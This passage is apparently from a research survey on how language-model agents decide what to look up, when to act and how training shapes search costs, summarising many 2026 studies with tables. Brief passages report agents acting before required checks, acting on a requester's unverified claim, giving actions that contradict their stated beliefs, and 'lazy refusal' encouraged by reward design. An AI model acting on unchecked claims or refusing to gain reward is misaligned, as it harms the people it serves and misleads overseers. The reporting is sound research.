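In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions where agents were likely to come across them. For the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench and the software repairs in SWE-Bench Verified, they added a file called "solution.sh" to the agent's working directory. For AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing email, they added a command described in its help text as returning the complete solution. The table gives the ranges for three models.

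| Tasks | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it opened, ran or called the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

Engländer and colleagues checked whether the agents left solutions unused because they suspected a trap. They had GLM-4.7, one of the three models, classify what it and GPT-OSS-120B wrote just after coming across a solution that they didn't use. No agent described the solution as suspicious in any of these runs, and on SWE-Bench the agents didn't mention it at all in at least about 97% of them. However, the agents may not have written down everything that influenced them.

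The agents were able to use the solutions. When told in the prompt to find and run the file, GPT-OSS-120B did so in 95% of Terminal-Bench runs, and its success rate rose from 56% to 82%. In a milder version, the model was asked only whether anything it had seen might be relevant, in a message sent when the file first appeared. This raised the share of runs in which it used the file from 37% to 53%.

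Much of this is a failure of search, because an agent that sees a file's name still has to open the file to learn what it contains. A forecaster who ranked look-ups by value would have put the solution first and usually been wrong. The agent's settings also mattered. Raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its use of the file on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%. Giving the model a dedicated editing tool on SWE-Bench reduced its use of the file from 17% to 11%, though it completed more tasks. Newer models may do better, since the models tested were already behind the best available in April 2026.

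An observer who saw only the tasks and the final answers could not tell whether an agent had ignored a solution or never come across it, because the agent would act the same way in both cases.

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) separates searching from acting more cleanly and tests newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In 131 of its tasks, the agent had to establish certain facts and then take one action, such as refunding a duplicate charge. Across ten combinations of model and harness, agents acted before the evidence was complete in 37% to 67% of the runs in which they acted at all. When they waited for the evidence, they acted correctly in 93% to 100% of runs for nine combinations and in 83% for the tenth. The agents were therefore much better at using complete evidence than at collecting it.

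Acting early doesn't necessarily violate obedience either. The refund may be legitimate even if the agent never checked, and then the action looks right for the state. If most requests are legitimate and each check uses up budget, acting before every check is done may even be optimal. Lin and colleagues count acting early as a failure because their tasks require the evidence, however much budget it takes to collect.

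They also made one decisive record unavailable in 43 tasks and reran three of the combinations. The agents acted less often than before, but still did so in 23, 20 and 23 tasks (47% to 54%). In 65 of these 66 runs, the agent had called the tool that should have supplied the record, though not necessarily before it acted. When the person making the request claimed that the missing record had already been checked and was satisfactory, the agents acted in only 6, 10 and 6 tasks, so they evidently reacted more to the doubtful claim than to the missing record.

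### Beliefs and actions with the evidence held fixed

If an agent searches badly, its final action says little about how well it decides. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, remove the search and give a model all the evidence at once. In one case, the model reads about a student's grades and must decide whether to offer academic support. Let c₁ be the cost of offering support to a student who would have stayed anyway, and c₂ the cost of failing to support one who drops out. The model should offer support when its probability of a dropout is at least

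c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

If unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, the threshold is 0.09. Swapping the two costs raises it to 0.91.

Yamin and colleagues first asked the model for the probability without mentioning costs or actions, and averaged five answers. In a new conversation, they gave it the same evidence along with the costs, and asked for both a probability and an action. Suppose a model first gives a probability of 0.6, which is below the 0.91 threshold for offering support. If it then gives 0.95 and offers support, the action fits its new belief, but that belief has changed without new evidence. If it repeats 0.6 and still offers support, its belief is stable but the action is wrong.

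Yamin and colleagues tested six small open models on 200 cases, with five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing them, and found that both errors were common. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their actions contradicted the probability in the same reply. Adding the costs also shifted their stated probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond the normal variation between answers. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the share of contradictory actions to 5–8% in three of the models, but the costs still shifted stated probabilities.

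The shifting beliefs are a problem for a forecaster who uses rational inattention, because in that theory higher stakes can change what an agent reads but not what it concludes from a given document. If stakes also change the conclusion, knowing exactly what the agent has read is not enough to work out its belief.

The two errors also seem to have different causes. After Yamin and colleagues trained the models on direct answers, unfamiliar descriptions of the costs made wrong actions more common but barely affected beliefs. Unfamiliar topics at least doubled the shifts in belief but left actions about as accurate. Both errors generally became less common when the researchers instead trained the models to keep their original belief and apply the costs to it.

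When a model's action contradicts its stated belief, the action may still be right, because the statement may leave out something the model has picked up from the evidence. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests for such omissions in medical diagnosis. If a model's stated probability of illness sums up everything it has learned about a patient, then its choice of diagnosis should not improve a prediction of whether the patient is ill that already uses that probability. In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the choice did improve the prediction. The improvement was fairly small for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and larger for Llama 4 Scout, where knowing the choice reduced the prediction error by an average of 15%.

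A test of obedience avoids this difficulty because it doesn't rely on the agent's reports. But when an agent fails the test, the result doesn't show whether the agent believed something wrong or just acted wrongly.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, try to separate the two without relying on reports. They had GPT-OSS-20B move through a small grid to fetch a key and unlock a door. They estimated the model's belief about its situation from its internal activity, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. These estimates let them split the expected loss from a move into two parts:

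expected loss = loss from not taking the best move given the belief + value of knowing the true state.

Before the model reasoned, its average loss was 0.68, of which 0.47 came from moves that didn't fit its belief. After reasoning, the loss was 0.58 and the part from such moves was 0.27, while the value of knowing the true state had risen from 0.21 to 0.31. Reasoning therefore seems to have brought the model's moves closer to its beliefs without making the beliefs more precise. The split is rough, because the inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Three moves give simpler evidence that the model didn't always act on its beliefs. In each, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and walked into the wall anyway.

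### Wording that matters after reading

Reading more could make an agent's choice depend less on how a question is phrased. The card experiment by Chandramouli and Gernand tests this with 11,519 choices by six models. In one scenario, the model chooses between a health programme that is certain to save 200 of 600 people and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. A mirrored version describes the certain option as 400 people dying. Some runs had a limit of two, three or four cards, and others had none. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as gains rather than losses.

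| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Both health programmes save 200 people on average, so an agent that cares only about the average is indifferent and could let the wording decide. The gaps without cards therefore don't by themselves show that a model chose badly. Indifference explains the gaps less well once the model has opened cards, because most of the cards' details count against the gamble. Yet with four cards, GPT-4o-mini chose the certain option every time under gain wording and only 34% of the time under loss wording. It may have given the cards little weight, or the wording may have changed its goal.

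The smaller gaps in other models are weak evidence that reading made them less sensitive to wording. Cards that favour the certain option would push a model towards it under loss wording even if the model were as sensitive as before. The prompt format also differed between the no-card and two-card conditions. None of these older models reasoned before answering, and Chandramouli and Gernand cite work by Ge and colleagues in which this kind of wording had little effect on reasoning models.

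### Text that an agent cannot ignore for free

An ideal agent can always ignore what it has read, so an unnecessary look-up wastes only the resources it uses. A trained model doesn't have that option, because a document's text remains part of the input to everything the model does next unless the harness removes it.

Suppose the code reviewer reads the test log and then a long, irrelevant style guide, which causes it to misread one log result in ten. It now approves 74% of safe changes and 26% of faulty ones, and its expected payoff falls from 0.24 to 0.13. The guide therefore has negative value even without counting the tokens used to read it. The new approval rates still satisfy obedience, so to an outside observer the reviewer would look like one with a slightly less reliable log. Its approval rates would violate obedience only if it misread more than 22% of the results.

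In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), irrelevant documents reduced a model's scores on factual questions by 30% to 40%, and training on examples with such documents reduced the drop to 10%. Relevant text can also lower accuracy. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), adding more high-quality worked examples eventually pushed accuracy below its level with no examples.

A stronger model's average score can hide the harm that irrelevant text does on some questions. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four standard tests. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any test. But on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, it lost an average of 10 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions, after a correction for chance. Gains on other questions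 largely offset these losses. Mistral Large 3 lost 47 points on the same measure.

The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of zero, so a forecaster could not have identified them from the text. A model's uncertainty about a question helped predict how much its accuracy would change but not in which direction. These models used little or no reasoning. When Zhang, Koyejo and Yang asked GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, the average size of the change on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points.

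*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the interference inside small open models. The researchers put irrelevant sentences such as "Computers are useful" before prompts such as "The capital of Germany is". Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to the point where it produces the next one. In some heads, the irrelevant sentence drew attention away from the question and weakened their support for the right answer. Blocking about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. The models could partly ignore the text, but only after this change to their internal workings.

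### Changing the payoffs or costs to fit

An economist could reply that these agents chose optimally and that the analyst misjudged their payoffs or the effort involved. An agent that ignores a solution may prefer to do its own work, or may find it hard to absorb everything on the screen.

An analyst can explain any finding that an agent leaves unused by redefining the costs. If a reviewer opens the log and rejects everything, the analyst can say it learned nothing because absorbing the log would have cost too much. The analyst can likewise treat the harm from the style guide as noise in the log. But no choice of costs can explain a reviewer that approves everything, because obedience holds for every information technology. These explanations also make it harder to forecast what the agent will do. If an agent learns only what it acts on, the analyst can no longer infer what it knows from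 a list of the files it opened.

Yamin and colleagues' test allows payoffs to depend only on the action and the true state. They point out that if payoffs could also depend on the evidence the agent has seen, the analyst could explain any behaviour by assigning a payoff of 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else.

Even a modest redefinition of the reviewer's loss weakens the prediction. When the loss is fixed at 3 for each faulty approval, obedience allows a quarter of all possible pairs of approval rates. If the analyst can set the loss to any positive number, obedience requires only that the reviewer approve safe changes at least as often as faulty ones, which allows half of the pairs. If the analyst also lets the reviewer be indifferent between its actions, obedience allows every pair.

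A redefined payoff is useful only if it predicts choices that the analyst didn't use to find it. A special dislike of losses would fit GPT-4o-mini's choices in the card experiment. But when the model could open cards, the gap between its choices under gain and loss wording varied by 35 to 48 points between versions that differed only in phrasing, so the analyst would need a new payoff for each version. A redefined payoff for the reviewer that approves everything would be easier to test. If the reviewer counts a faulty approval as a loss of 1, it should stop approving changes unread when fewer than half of them are safe.

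## Experiments that train agents to weigh the cost of looking

Most of the agents described so far had no special training in how much to look up, and an analyst often had to guess what they were trying to achieve. Reinforcement learning removes some of this guesswork. A model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to favour the behaviour that scored well. The researcher writes the scoring rule, called the reward, and so knows how much a right answer adds to the score and how much each look-up subtracts. If training brought agents close to the best policy for their reward, an analyst could work out that policy and use it to predict their look-ups.

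### Rewards that leave out the cost of calls or pay for them

The simplest reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. Extra searches don't reduce this reward, so an optimiser would keep searching as long as this might help. In *MASH*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, with this reward and a cap of three searches. It averaged 3.00 searches on HotpotQA's two-fact questions and 1.0 on the simpler questions in Natural Questions. The cap was therefore a good predictor of the number of searches on the harder questions but not on the easier ones.

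Some methods reward an agent for making search calls, whether or not the calls help. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists one such method, ReZero, which gives a reward of 1 for the first retry of a search, γ for the second, γ² for the third and so on, if the output has the right format. With γ = 0.5, three retries give a total reward of 1.75. An agent that maximised this reward together with a reward for correct answers would keep searching after finding the answer, unless further searching made a correct final answer less likely.

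Other rewards lead agents to search too little. Suppose a model earns 0.3 for refusing to answer and 1 for a right answer. If searching gives it a 25% chance of being right, it earns more on average by refusing at once. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "lazy refusal" and counters it by adjusting the reward for refusing to how often the model can answer each question. *R²-Searcher* (2026) describes a milder version, in which an agent may stop after one search when a question needs several. Removing a penalty for this behaviour substantially lowered performance.

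The form of a penalty matters as well as its size. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) reduces the reward for a right answer if the model searched at all. For a model that maximises this reward, the penalty would therefore discourage the first search but not any later ones.

### The same reward with different results

Gul and colleagues also tried penalising searches. They multiply the reward for a right answer by a factor that usually shrinks with each search beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt at the same question. They prove that the best policy answers from memory only when its chance of being right unaided exceeds the reward it could expect from searching. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time from memory and 60% of the time after one search. If the factor after one search is 0.9, the expected reward from searching is 0.54, so the model should search. If the factor is 0.5, the expected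 reward is 0.30, so the model should answer from memory.

The table's second column shows how much of its reward an attempt keeps after one search if another attempt answered the same question correctly without searching.

| Penalty | Reward left | Natural Questions: searches / accuracy | HotpotQA: searches / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.00 / 57% | 3.00 / 56% |
| Mild | 90% | 1.00 / 60% | 1.14 / 55% |
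| Medium | 50% (80% on HotpotQA) | 0.65 / 54% | 1.07 / 54% |
| Strict | 0% | 0.64 / 56% | 1.10 / 53% |

On Natural Questions, the model still searched once per question under the mild penalty. An optimiser would have skipped some of those searches, because when it is certain to answer correctly, it earns 1 without a search and 0.9 with one. The harsher penalties made the model more selective.

The three penalised models in the table were first trained on examples with a randomly chosen number of searches, from zero to two. Without this step, the model with the mild penalty averaged 0.81 searches on HotpotQA instead of 1.14, and got 45% of questions right instead of 55%. An analyst who knew only the payoffs and costs would have made the same forecast for both versions. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model already produces, and Gul and colleagues report that without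 varied examples first, it can produce a model that always searches or never does.

*SAAS* (2026) addresses a related problem by penalising searches differently depending on the question. Every search reduces the reward if the question doesn't need one; otherwise, only searches beyond the fewest in any correct attempt do. An ideal optimiser wouldn't need this distinction, because a uniform penalty per search would already lead it to search on some questions and not on others. *SAAS* argues that a uniform penalty fails because questions differ in how much they depend on searching, which suggests that training with one doesn't reliably find the ideal policy.

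### Training at several prices

An agent could learn the right policy for one observation penalty and still fail when the penalty changes. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) varied the penalty during training in *Calibrate-Then-Act*. Their agent, based on the open model Qwen3-8B, answers questions about data files without knowing three details of each file's format, such as which character separates the columns. It can run a test that reveals one detail, or guess the format from the file's name and run code based on that guess. Each test and each code run multiplies the final reward by a factor below 1. Depending on the task, one code run reduces the reward as much as half a test, one test, two tests or four.

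The best first step depends on that ratio. Suppose each test cuts the reward by 10%, and the agent has a 30% chance of guessing all three details correctly from the file's name. The table shows the expected reward from two plans.

| One run costs as much as | Test all three details, then run | Run first, and test only if that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Half a test | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Four tests | 0.48 | 0.42 |

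Ordinary reinforcement learning on this reward raised the agent's average reward from 0.229 to 0.259 and reduced the number of tests from 2.67 to 2.13 per task. But the agent still ran a test before any code on every task, whatever the penalties were. An analyst could have predicted its first step perfectly from this habit, but would often have been wrong if they had assumed it followed the best plan.

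Ding and colleagues then trained a small separate model to estimate the format from the file's name, and put its probabilities in the agent's prompt. With reinforcement learning, this agent reached an average reward of 0.268 and ran code first more often when the penalty for a run was low. Its advantage over ordinary training was 0.022 when the penalty for a run was half that for a test, and 0.012 when the penalties were equal. At the two higher ratios, where testing first is more often right, the two methods did not differ significantly. The agent's average reward fell to 0.251 when the probabilities were uninformative and to 0.203 when they were confidently wrong, both below the result of ordinary training.

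A simpler game suggests that the agent was held back more by not knowing the odds than by being unable to use them. One of three boxes contains a prize. The agent can check a box, which multiplies the prize by a known factor, or commit to one. The best policy is to commit once the probability that some box holds the prize exceeds that factor, and otherwise to check the likeliest box. Given the odds but no training for the game, Qwen3-8B followed this policy in 94% of games when it could reason first and in 20% when it couldn't. In one game without reasoning, the factor was 0.2 and the odds were 4%, 68% and 28%. The model planned to check the first two boxes before committing, which was worth about 0.05 on average, while committing to the second box at once was worth 0.68.

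The file-reading agent's success doesn't show that it could handle unfamiliar costs. Ding and colleagues tested it with the same four price ratios, tools and type of task they had used in training.

There is better evidence on new prices from Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*. Their assistant receives ambiguous questions and can guess what the user meant, answer several interpretations, or ask. The prompt states a price α for each clarifying question and a price β for each word of the answer, and the reward is

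accuracy − α × (questions asked) − β × (words in the answer).

Berant and colleagues sampled many conversations under different penalties, found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward for each penalty, and trained the assistant on the best examples of that sequence. Models that were only given the penalties in their prompts didn't respond to them properly, even when they reasoned first. The trained assistant did, and it also adjusted to penalties that were absent from its training.

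This result is more useful to a forecaster than a high score at a fixed penalty, because it shows that an agent can learn to respond to a stated penalty. You et al. found no reliable response of this kind in models that had only read the penalties. But asking a user what a question means is a narrow kind of look-up, and an assistant that has learned the value of one more question may not be able to judge whether to read another file.

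### Learning when to stop

An agent can also learn when to stop looking from examples instead of from penalties for looking. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to judge when a simulated doctor has asked a patient enough questions. A second model asks the questions and a third makes the diagnosis.

For training, Liu and colleagues picked conversations in which the patient's last answer raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points, and labelled them "terminate". They then replaced the last question in each with one that left the chance below 30%, and labelled the new version "continue". Both versions contain the same number of questions, so the model can't tell them apart by counting. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each label, and the model learned to give a reason before deciding.

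The baseline, the same model trained on an equal number of ordinary examples, became more likely to stop as a conversation went on, regardless of what the patient had said. Models trained on the matched pairs became more likely to stop when the decisive answer arrived. On 102 new conversations, half of which included the decisive answer, the full method made the right decision 66% of the time, compared with 57% for the untrained model. Training on the pairs without the explanations scored 85%, but Liu and colleagues found that the explanations improved the diagnoses overall.

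The skill carried over only partly to skin diseases, which were not in the training set. The method still did better than stopping after a fixed number of questions, but by less than before, while the untrained model and the baseline did worse than stopping after a fixed number. Liu and colleagues also applied the method to competition mathematics, where it solved more problems with fewer tokens. They trained a separate model for this, so although the method worked in both domains, the result doesn't show that one agent can move between them.

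The medical model also could not adapt to a change in the cost of a question, because its labels depended only on the chance of a correct diagnosis and its prompt stated no cost. It would ask just as many questions if the cost of each were ten times as high. Adding reinforcement learning with a reward that also omitted this cost made the conversations longer.

*Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues, 2026) uses temporary supervision instead. During training, a controller scores each search by how much new information it brings and how much that information helps with the answer. If several searches in a row score badly, the controller prompts the agent to stop searching. If the agent tries to stop while its searches are still productive and it is still unsure of the right answer, the controller prompts it to search once more. The agent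 also learns to open a full passage only when the title and first sentence look useful. The controller intervenes less as training goes on and is absent during testing.

The baseline was Search-R1, which learns only from whether its final answers are right. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the new method was 8.6 percentage points more accurate than Search-R1 with a 3-billion-parameter model (41.1% against 32.5%) and 9.4 points more accurate with a 7-billion-parameter model. The 9.4-point gain shrinks to about 5 points when the baseline is another version of Search-R1 that did better at that size.

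Xiong and colleagues also checked whether the smaller agent stopped at the right time, by forcing it to search once more or by removing its last search.

| Question set | Searches without the controller in training | Searches with it | Correct | Correct after one extra search | Correct without the last search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.0 | 1.6 | 53.3% | 51.8% | 40.1% |
| HotpotQA | 1.8 | 2.4 | 40.2% | 38.1% | 29.4% |

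On average, the agent stopped at about the right point for an agent with no penalty for searching. The last search raised accuracy by 13 percentage points on Natural Questions and 11 on HotpotQA. If a right answer earned a reward of 1 and each search subtracted 0.15, that last search would not be worth making on average. The agent would still make it, because its training reward included no penalty per search.

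The gains carried over to new questions, though they were smaller. Xiong and colleagues trained on two of the seven question sets, where the average gain over their Search-R1 baseline was about 13 points for both model sizes. On the other five, it was about 7 points for the smaller model and 8 for the larger. The method also beat Search-R1 with a different search engine. They didn't test it with several tools or with sources that change over time.

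### Environments built from solved problems

To measure how far an agent's choices are from the best ones, a researcher needs to know the best ones. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, ensure this by starting with the solution. They generate a mathematical problem, such as how much stock to order in each period, and solve it. A language model then writes a realistic setting around the problem, with a database and at least ten tools. The agent doesn't see the numbers behind the problem and has to find out what it needs by calling the tools. Its score is

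(u − u₀) / (u* − u₀),

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where u is the agent's payoff, u* is the best payoff possible with full information, and u₀ is the payoff from a simple fixed policy.

Shen and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 2,200 of these environments, which covered managing stock, planning delivery routes and negotiating. The model's average score on five types of problem, three of them absent from training, rose from 0.204 to 0.815. Qwen3.7-Max, a reference model that did not receive this training, scored 0.429.

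Most of this gain has little to do with choosing what to look up. When Shen and colleagues revealed all the hidden numbers at the start, training still raised the model's average score from 0.231 to 0.875. Having to find the numbers lowered the untrained model's score by only 0.03 and the trained model's by 0.06. The training mainly taught the model to carry out a plan over many steps, since the model could already solve nearly all the problems when they were written out in full.

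Five other types of problem, also absent from training, are more relevant to look-ups because they penalise observations, limit them or require the agent to decide when to stop.

| Type of problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Paying to inspect options, then choosing one | 0.310 | 0.376 |
| Viewing options in turn, with no going back | 0.350 | 0.767 |
| Choosing sites, with limited look-ups | 0.390 | 0.646 |
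| Scheduling jobs, with limited look-ups | 0.522 | 0.607 |
| Scheduling jobs with due dates, with limited look-ups | 0.390 | 0.537 |

The smallest gain was on paid inspections, which resemble the boxes in Weitzman's search problem. A score of 1 on this type means matching an agent that knows in advance which option to inspect, so even the best search policy would score lower. The table therefore doesn't show how much room for improvement remained.

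In one example of this type, the agent could inspect up to 14 options, each at its own price. The untrained model found the option it eventually chose, worth 93.29, after two cheap inspections. It then inspected all the others, paid 134 in total and ended with −40.71. The trained model chose the same option after eight inspections that cost 27, and ended with 66.29. The six inspections it skipped would have cost about 18 each, against an average of 3.4 for the eight it made, and none would have revealed a better choice.

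The trained model's stated reason was close to Weitzman's rule. It wrote that more inspections would lower its net payoff unless one revealed something "dramatically higher than 93.29", which it described as unlikely. But Shen and colleagues present the example only as an illustration, and the small average gain suggests that the model's stopping improved much less in most cases. All the scores come from one training run and one evaluation seed.

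The training also helped on other researchers' tests. The average final balance in a 365-day simulation of an online business rose from 54,294 to 182,844, and a travel-planning score rose from 0.700 to 0.794. These results show that the training transfers to new tools and domains, but they measure how well the agent did, not whether it made the right look-ups.

### What a high score leaves open

A high reward is weak evidence that an agent chooses its look-ups optimally. In the file-reading experiment, the agent that always tested first earned 97% as much as the one that adapted to the penalties for its actions. A researcher comparing only average rewards might conclude that the two had learned nearly the same policy, although they often began differently when the penalty for a run was small.

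Comparing each look-up with the best one is a stricter check, but its result holds only for the conditions tested. If Ding and colleagues had used only tasks where a run costs as much as four tests, the agent that always tested first could have appeared to choose optimally. An analyst could then have predicted its first step from the payoffs and costs, but the same method would have failed once runs had a low cost. To rule this out, a researcher would have to train an agent at some costs, evaluate it at others that call for a different first look-up, and then repeat the evaluation with new tools and new kinds of task. Even then, the evidence would show that training had converged on the best policy in those environments, not that the agent would find the best policy in every other environment.

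## Forecasting look-ups from activity records and internal states

Even after training, an agent's look-ups can't be reliably predicted from the best policy. A forecaster can instead collect many past runs, find what tended to come before each look-up, and assume that the pattern will continue. This statistical approach requires neither the best policy nor a model of the search procedure. The patterns can come from activity records, such as logs of tool calls and token counts, or from a model's internal states, the numbers it computes as it processes text, if the forecaster has access to them.

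Such a forecast is useful only if it beats a simple guess, such as the agent's usual behaviour.

### Whether the model needs a tool

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduce When2Tool, a set of 18 environments with 2,700 test tasks in which an agent can answer directly or use a tool, such as a calculator or a document search. The arithmetic ranges from simple sums to calculations with numbers in the trillions, and the factual questions range from the capital of France to facts about invented places that no model could know.

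The researchers ran six open models without tools and counted each model as needing a tool for the tasks it failed. They then trained a linear classifier to predict this need from a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers. The classifier uses the numbers from after the model has read the task but before it has written anything.

After training on 900 tasks, the classifier worked well on the 2,250 test tasks that didn't involve a chain of steps. Given one task for which the model needed a tool and one for which it didn't, the classifier scored the first higher 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Without retraining, the figure for one model fell to between 67% and 80% on six sets of search questions.

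The classifier may partly be detecting how hard a task looks. Sun and colleagues trained another classifier only to separate easy tasks from hard ones, and it was also fairly useful for deciding when to call a tool. They don't claim that their main classifier is independent of such surface cues.

They also used the classifier to steer the models. If it predicted that a model didn't need a tool, the harness began the model's reply with a sentence saying it could solve the task directly. Otherwise, the reply began with a sentence saying it needed a tool. On average, this cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The effect on accuracy differed widely between models, with Llama-3.1-8B losing 9.8 points and Llama-3.3-70B gaining 5.2.

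The opening sentence also had little effect on Llama-3.3-70B. When Sun and colleagues raised the score required to recommend a tool from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's tool calls fell only from 2,976 to 2,804. When the harness forced the reply to begin in the format of either an answer or a tool call, the same change cut calls from 3,609 to 366. The classifier's output therefore predicted this model's behaviour well only when the harness enforced it.

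### Whether the model will call one

A model does not always call a tool only when it needs one. With no steering, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, although it could solve about three quarters of those tasks without tools.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measure the difference directly. They gave four open models 4,000 arithmetic problems and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. They counted a model as needing a tool for a question if it failed at least once in ten attempts without one. They then offered a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether the model called it.

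The table uses their counts to compare how often two forecasts would have been right. The first assumes perfect knowledge of when a model needs a tool, and predicts a call in exactly those cases. The second always predicts no call.

| Model | Arithmetic: call if needed | Arithmetic: never call | TruthfulQA: call if needed | TruthfulQA: never call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58% | 51% | 69% | 78% |
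| Qwen3-4B | 73% | 82% | 58% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 81% | 69% | 73% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46% | 72% | 67% | 80% |

In seven of the eight cases, always predicting no call would have worked better than predicting from the model's needs. Even a perfect version of Sun and colleagues' classifier would therefore have been poor at predicting what these models did.

Cheng and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on the calls themselves. They scored it with a correlation that is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for either guessing or always predicting the same thing. In nearly every model, the score was at least 0.4 across many layers and positions in the text, so internal states contain information about the coming call.

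The two classifiers rely on different information. At the point where the model chooses its first word, the patterns that indicate a need and a call are almost unrelated. Models also often failed to act on a need even when the need classifier was confident, so uncertainty about the need doesn't explain the gap.

A forecast from internal states gives little warning, because the classifier reads those states just before the model starts to reply. The forecast also covers only one decision, and the result of the first call will change the internal states that precede the second.

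### Which tool, and what the model asks it

An agent may also have to choose among several tools. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) average a model's internal state over two or three example requests for each tool, then assign a new request to the tool whose average is closest. This method usually identifies the right tool, but a separate program that reads only the request does about as well. On a harder set with ten similar tools, the internal states identified the right tool for 43% to 77% of requests, depending on the model, compared with 75% for the separate program.

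Shuffling the list of tools gives a better test, because it sometimes changes the model's choice without changing the request. A program that uses only the request has no information about which choice goes with which order, so it will be right half the time. For Gemma 3 4B, the internal state matched the choice made under the same order 172 times and the other choice 75 times. For Qwen 3 4B, the split was 76 to 76, and for Llama 3.1 8B it was 92 to 80, which failed the test the researchers had set in advance. So for two of the three models, there is no clear evidence that this method forecasts the choice better than the request alone.

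A model's internal state influences which tool it calls. Adding the difference between two tools' average internal states to the model's own made it call the intended tool for 56% to 78% of pairs of tools. But this shows that a developer can change a choice, which is easier than forecasting one made without interference.

Another method uses the model to predict its own tool calls. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) copies the conversation once the model has written its first token and forces the copy to write a tool call immediately, while the original continues reasoning. With Qwen3-32B, the copy's choice of tool matched the original's later choice 74.6% to 99.6% of the time across five sets of tasks. But if an agent uses the same search tool for nearly everything, always predicting that tool would be almost as accurate.

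Predicting the exact request, such as which file the agent will open, is harder, and for look-ups it often matters more. The copy predicted the whole request correctly between 7.6% and 83.9% of the time, with the lowest figure on GAIA, a set of research questions. Accuracy on GAIA rose to 61.0% when Bai, Lv and colleagues made the copy after 80% of the model's reasoning, and to 97.5% when they made it at the end, when the original was about to make the call anyway.

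The copy also can't forecast whether the original will make a call, because the copy has to write one. It wrote a sensible call on nine of 11 turns where the original made none. This method needs no theory of the search procedure, but it has to run that procedure to get a forecast. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) goes further and trains the agent to predict its own next call. It reports better predictions with no loss of success on search questions and in conversations that use tools, but its tests don't cover writing and running code or browsing the web.

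### How look-ups change during a run

Activity records, which are available for closed models too, can show when an agent tends to gather information, even if not what it will look for. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had five models play a grid game in which the player collects keys and leaves through a door. The player sees only nearby squares but can use energy to see further for one step or to reveal hidden squares.

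GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini and two Gemini 3 models made most of these look-ups in their first few steps and almost none later. GPT-5 mini made far more of them early on than the other three. Qwen3 mostly skipped them and experimented with unfamiliar squares instead, and it almost never won. The model's name and the step number would help a forecaster, but the researchers report average patterns, not forecasts of new games. The patterns also leave out the new squares that came into view as the agents walked.

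The early peak depends on the environment as well as the model. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka hid more of the grid, GPT-5 mini's average number of revealing actions rose from 0 to 2.6. They ran only five games per setting, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

Coding agents keep making look-ups until late in a run. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, recorded eight models working on 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, with four runs for each repair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 30% of its rounds for searching and reading code, 34% for making and refining edits, 17% for running tests and other checks, which are also look-ups, and the rest for setting up and finishing.

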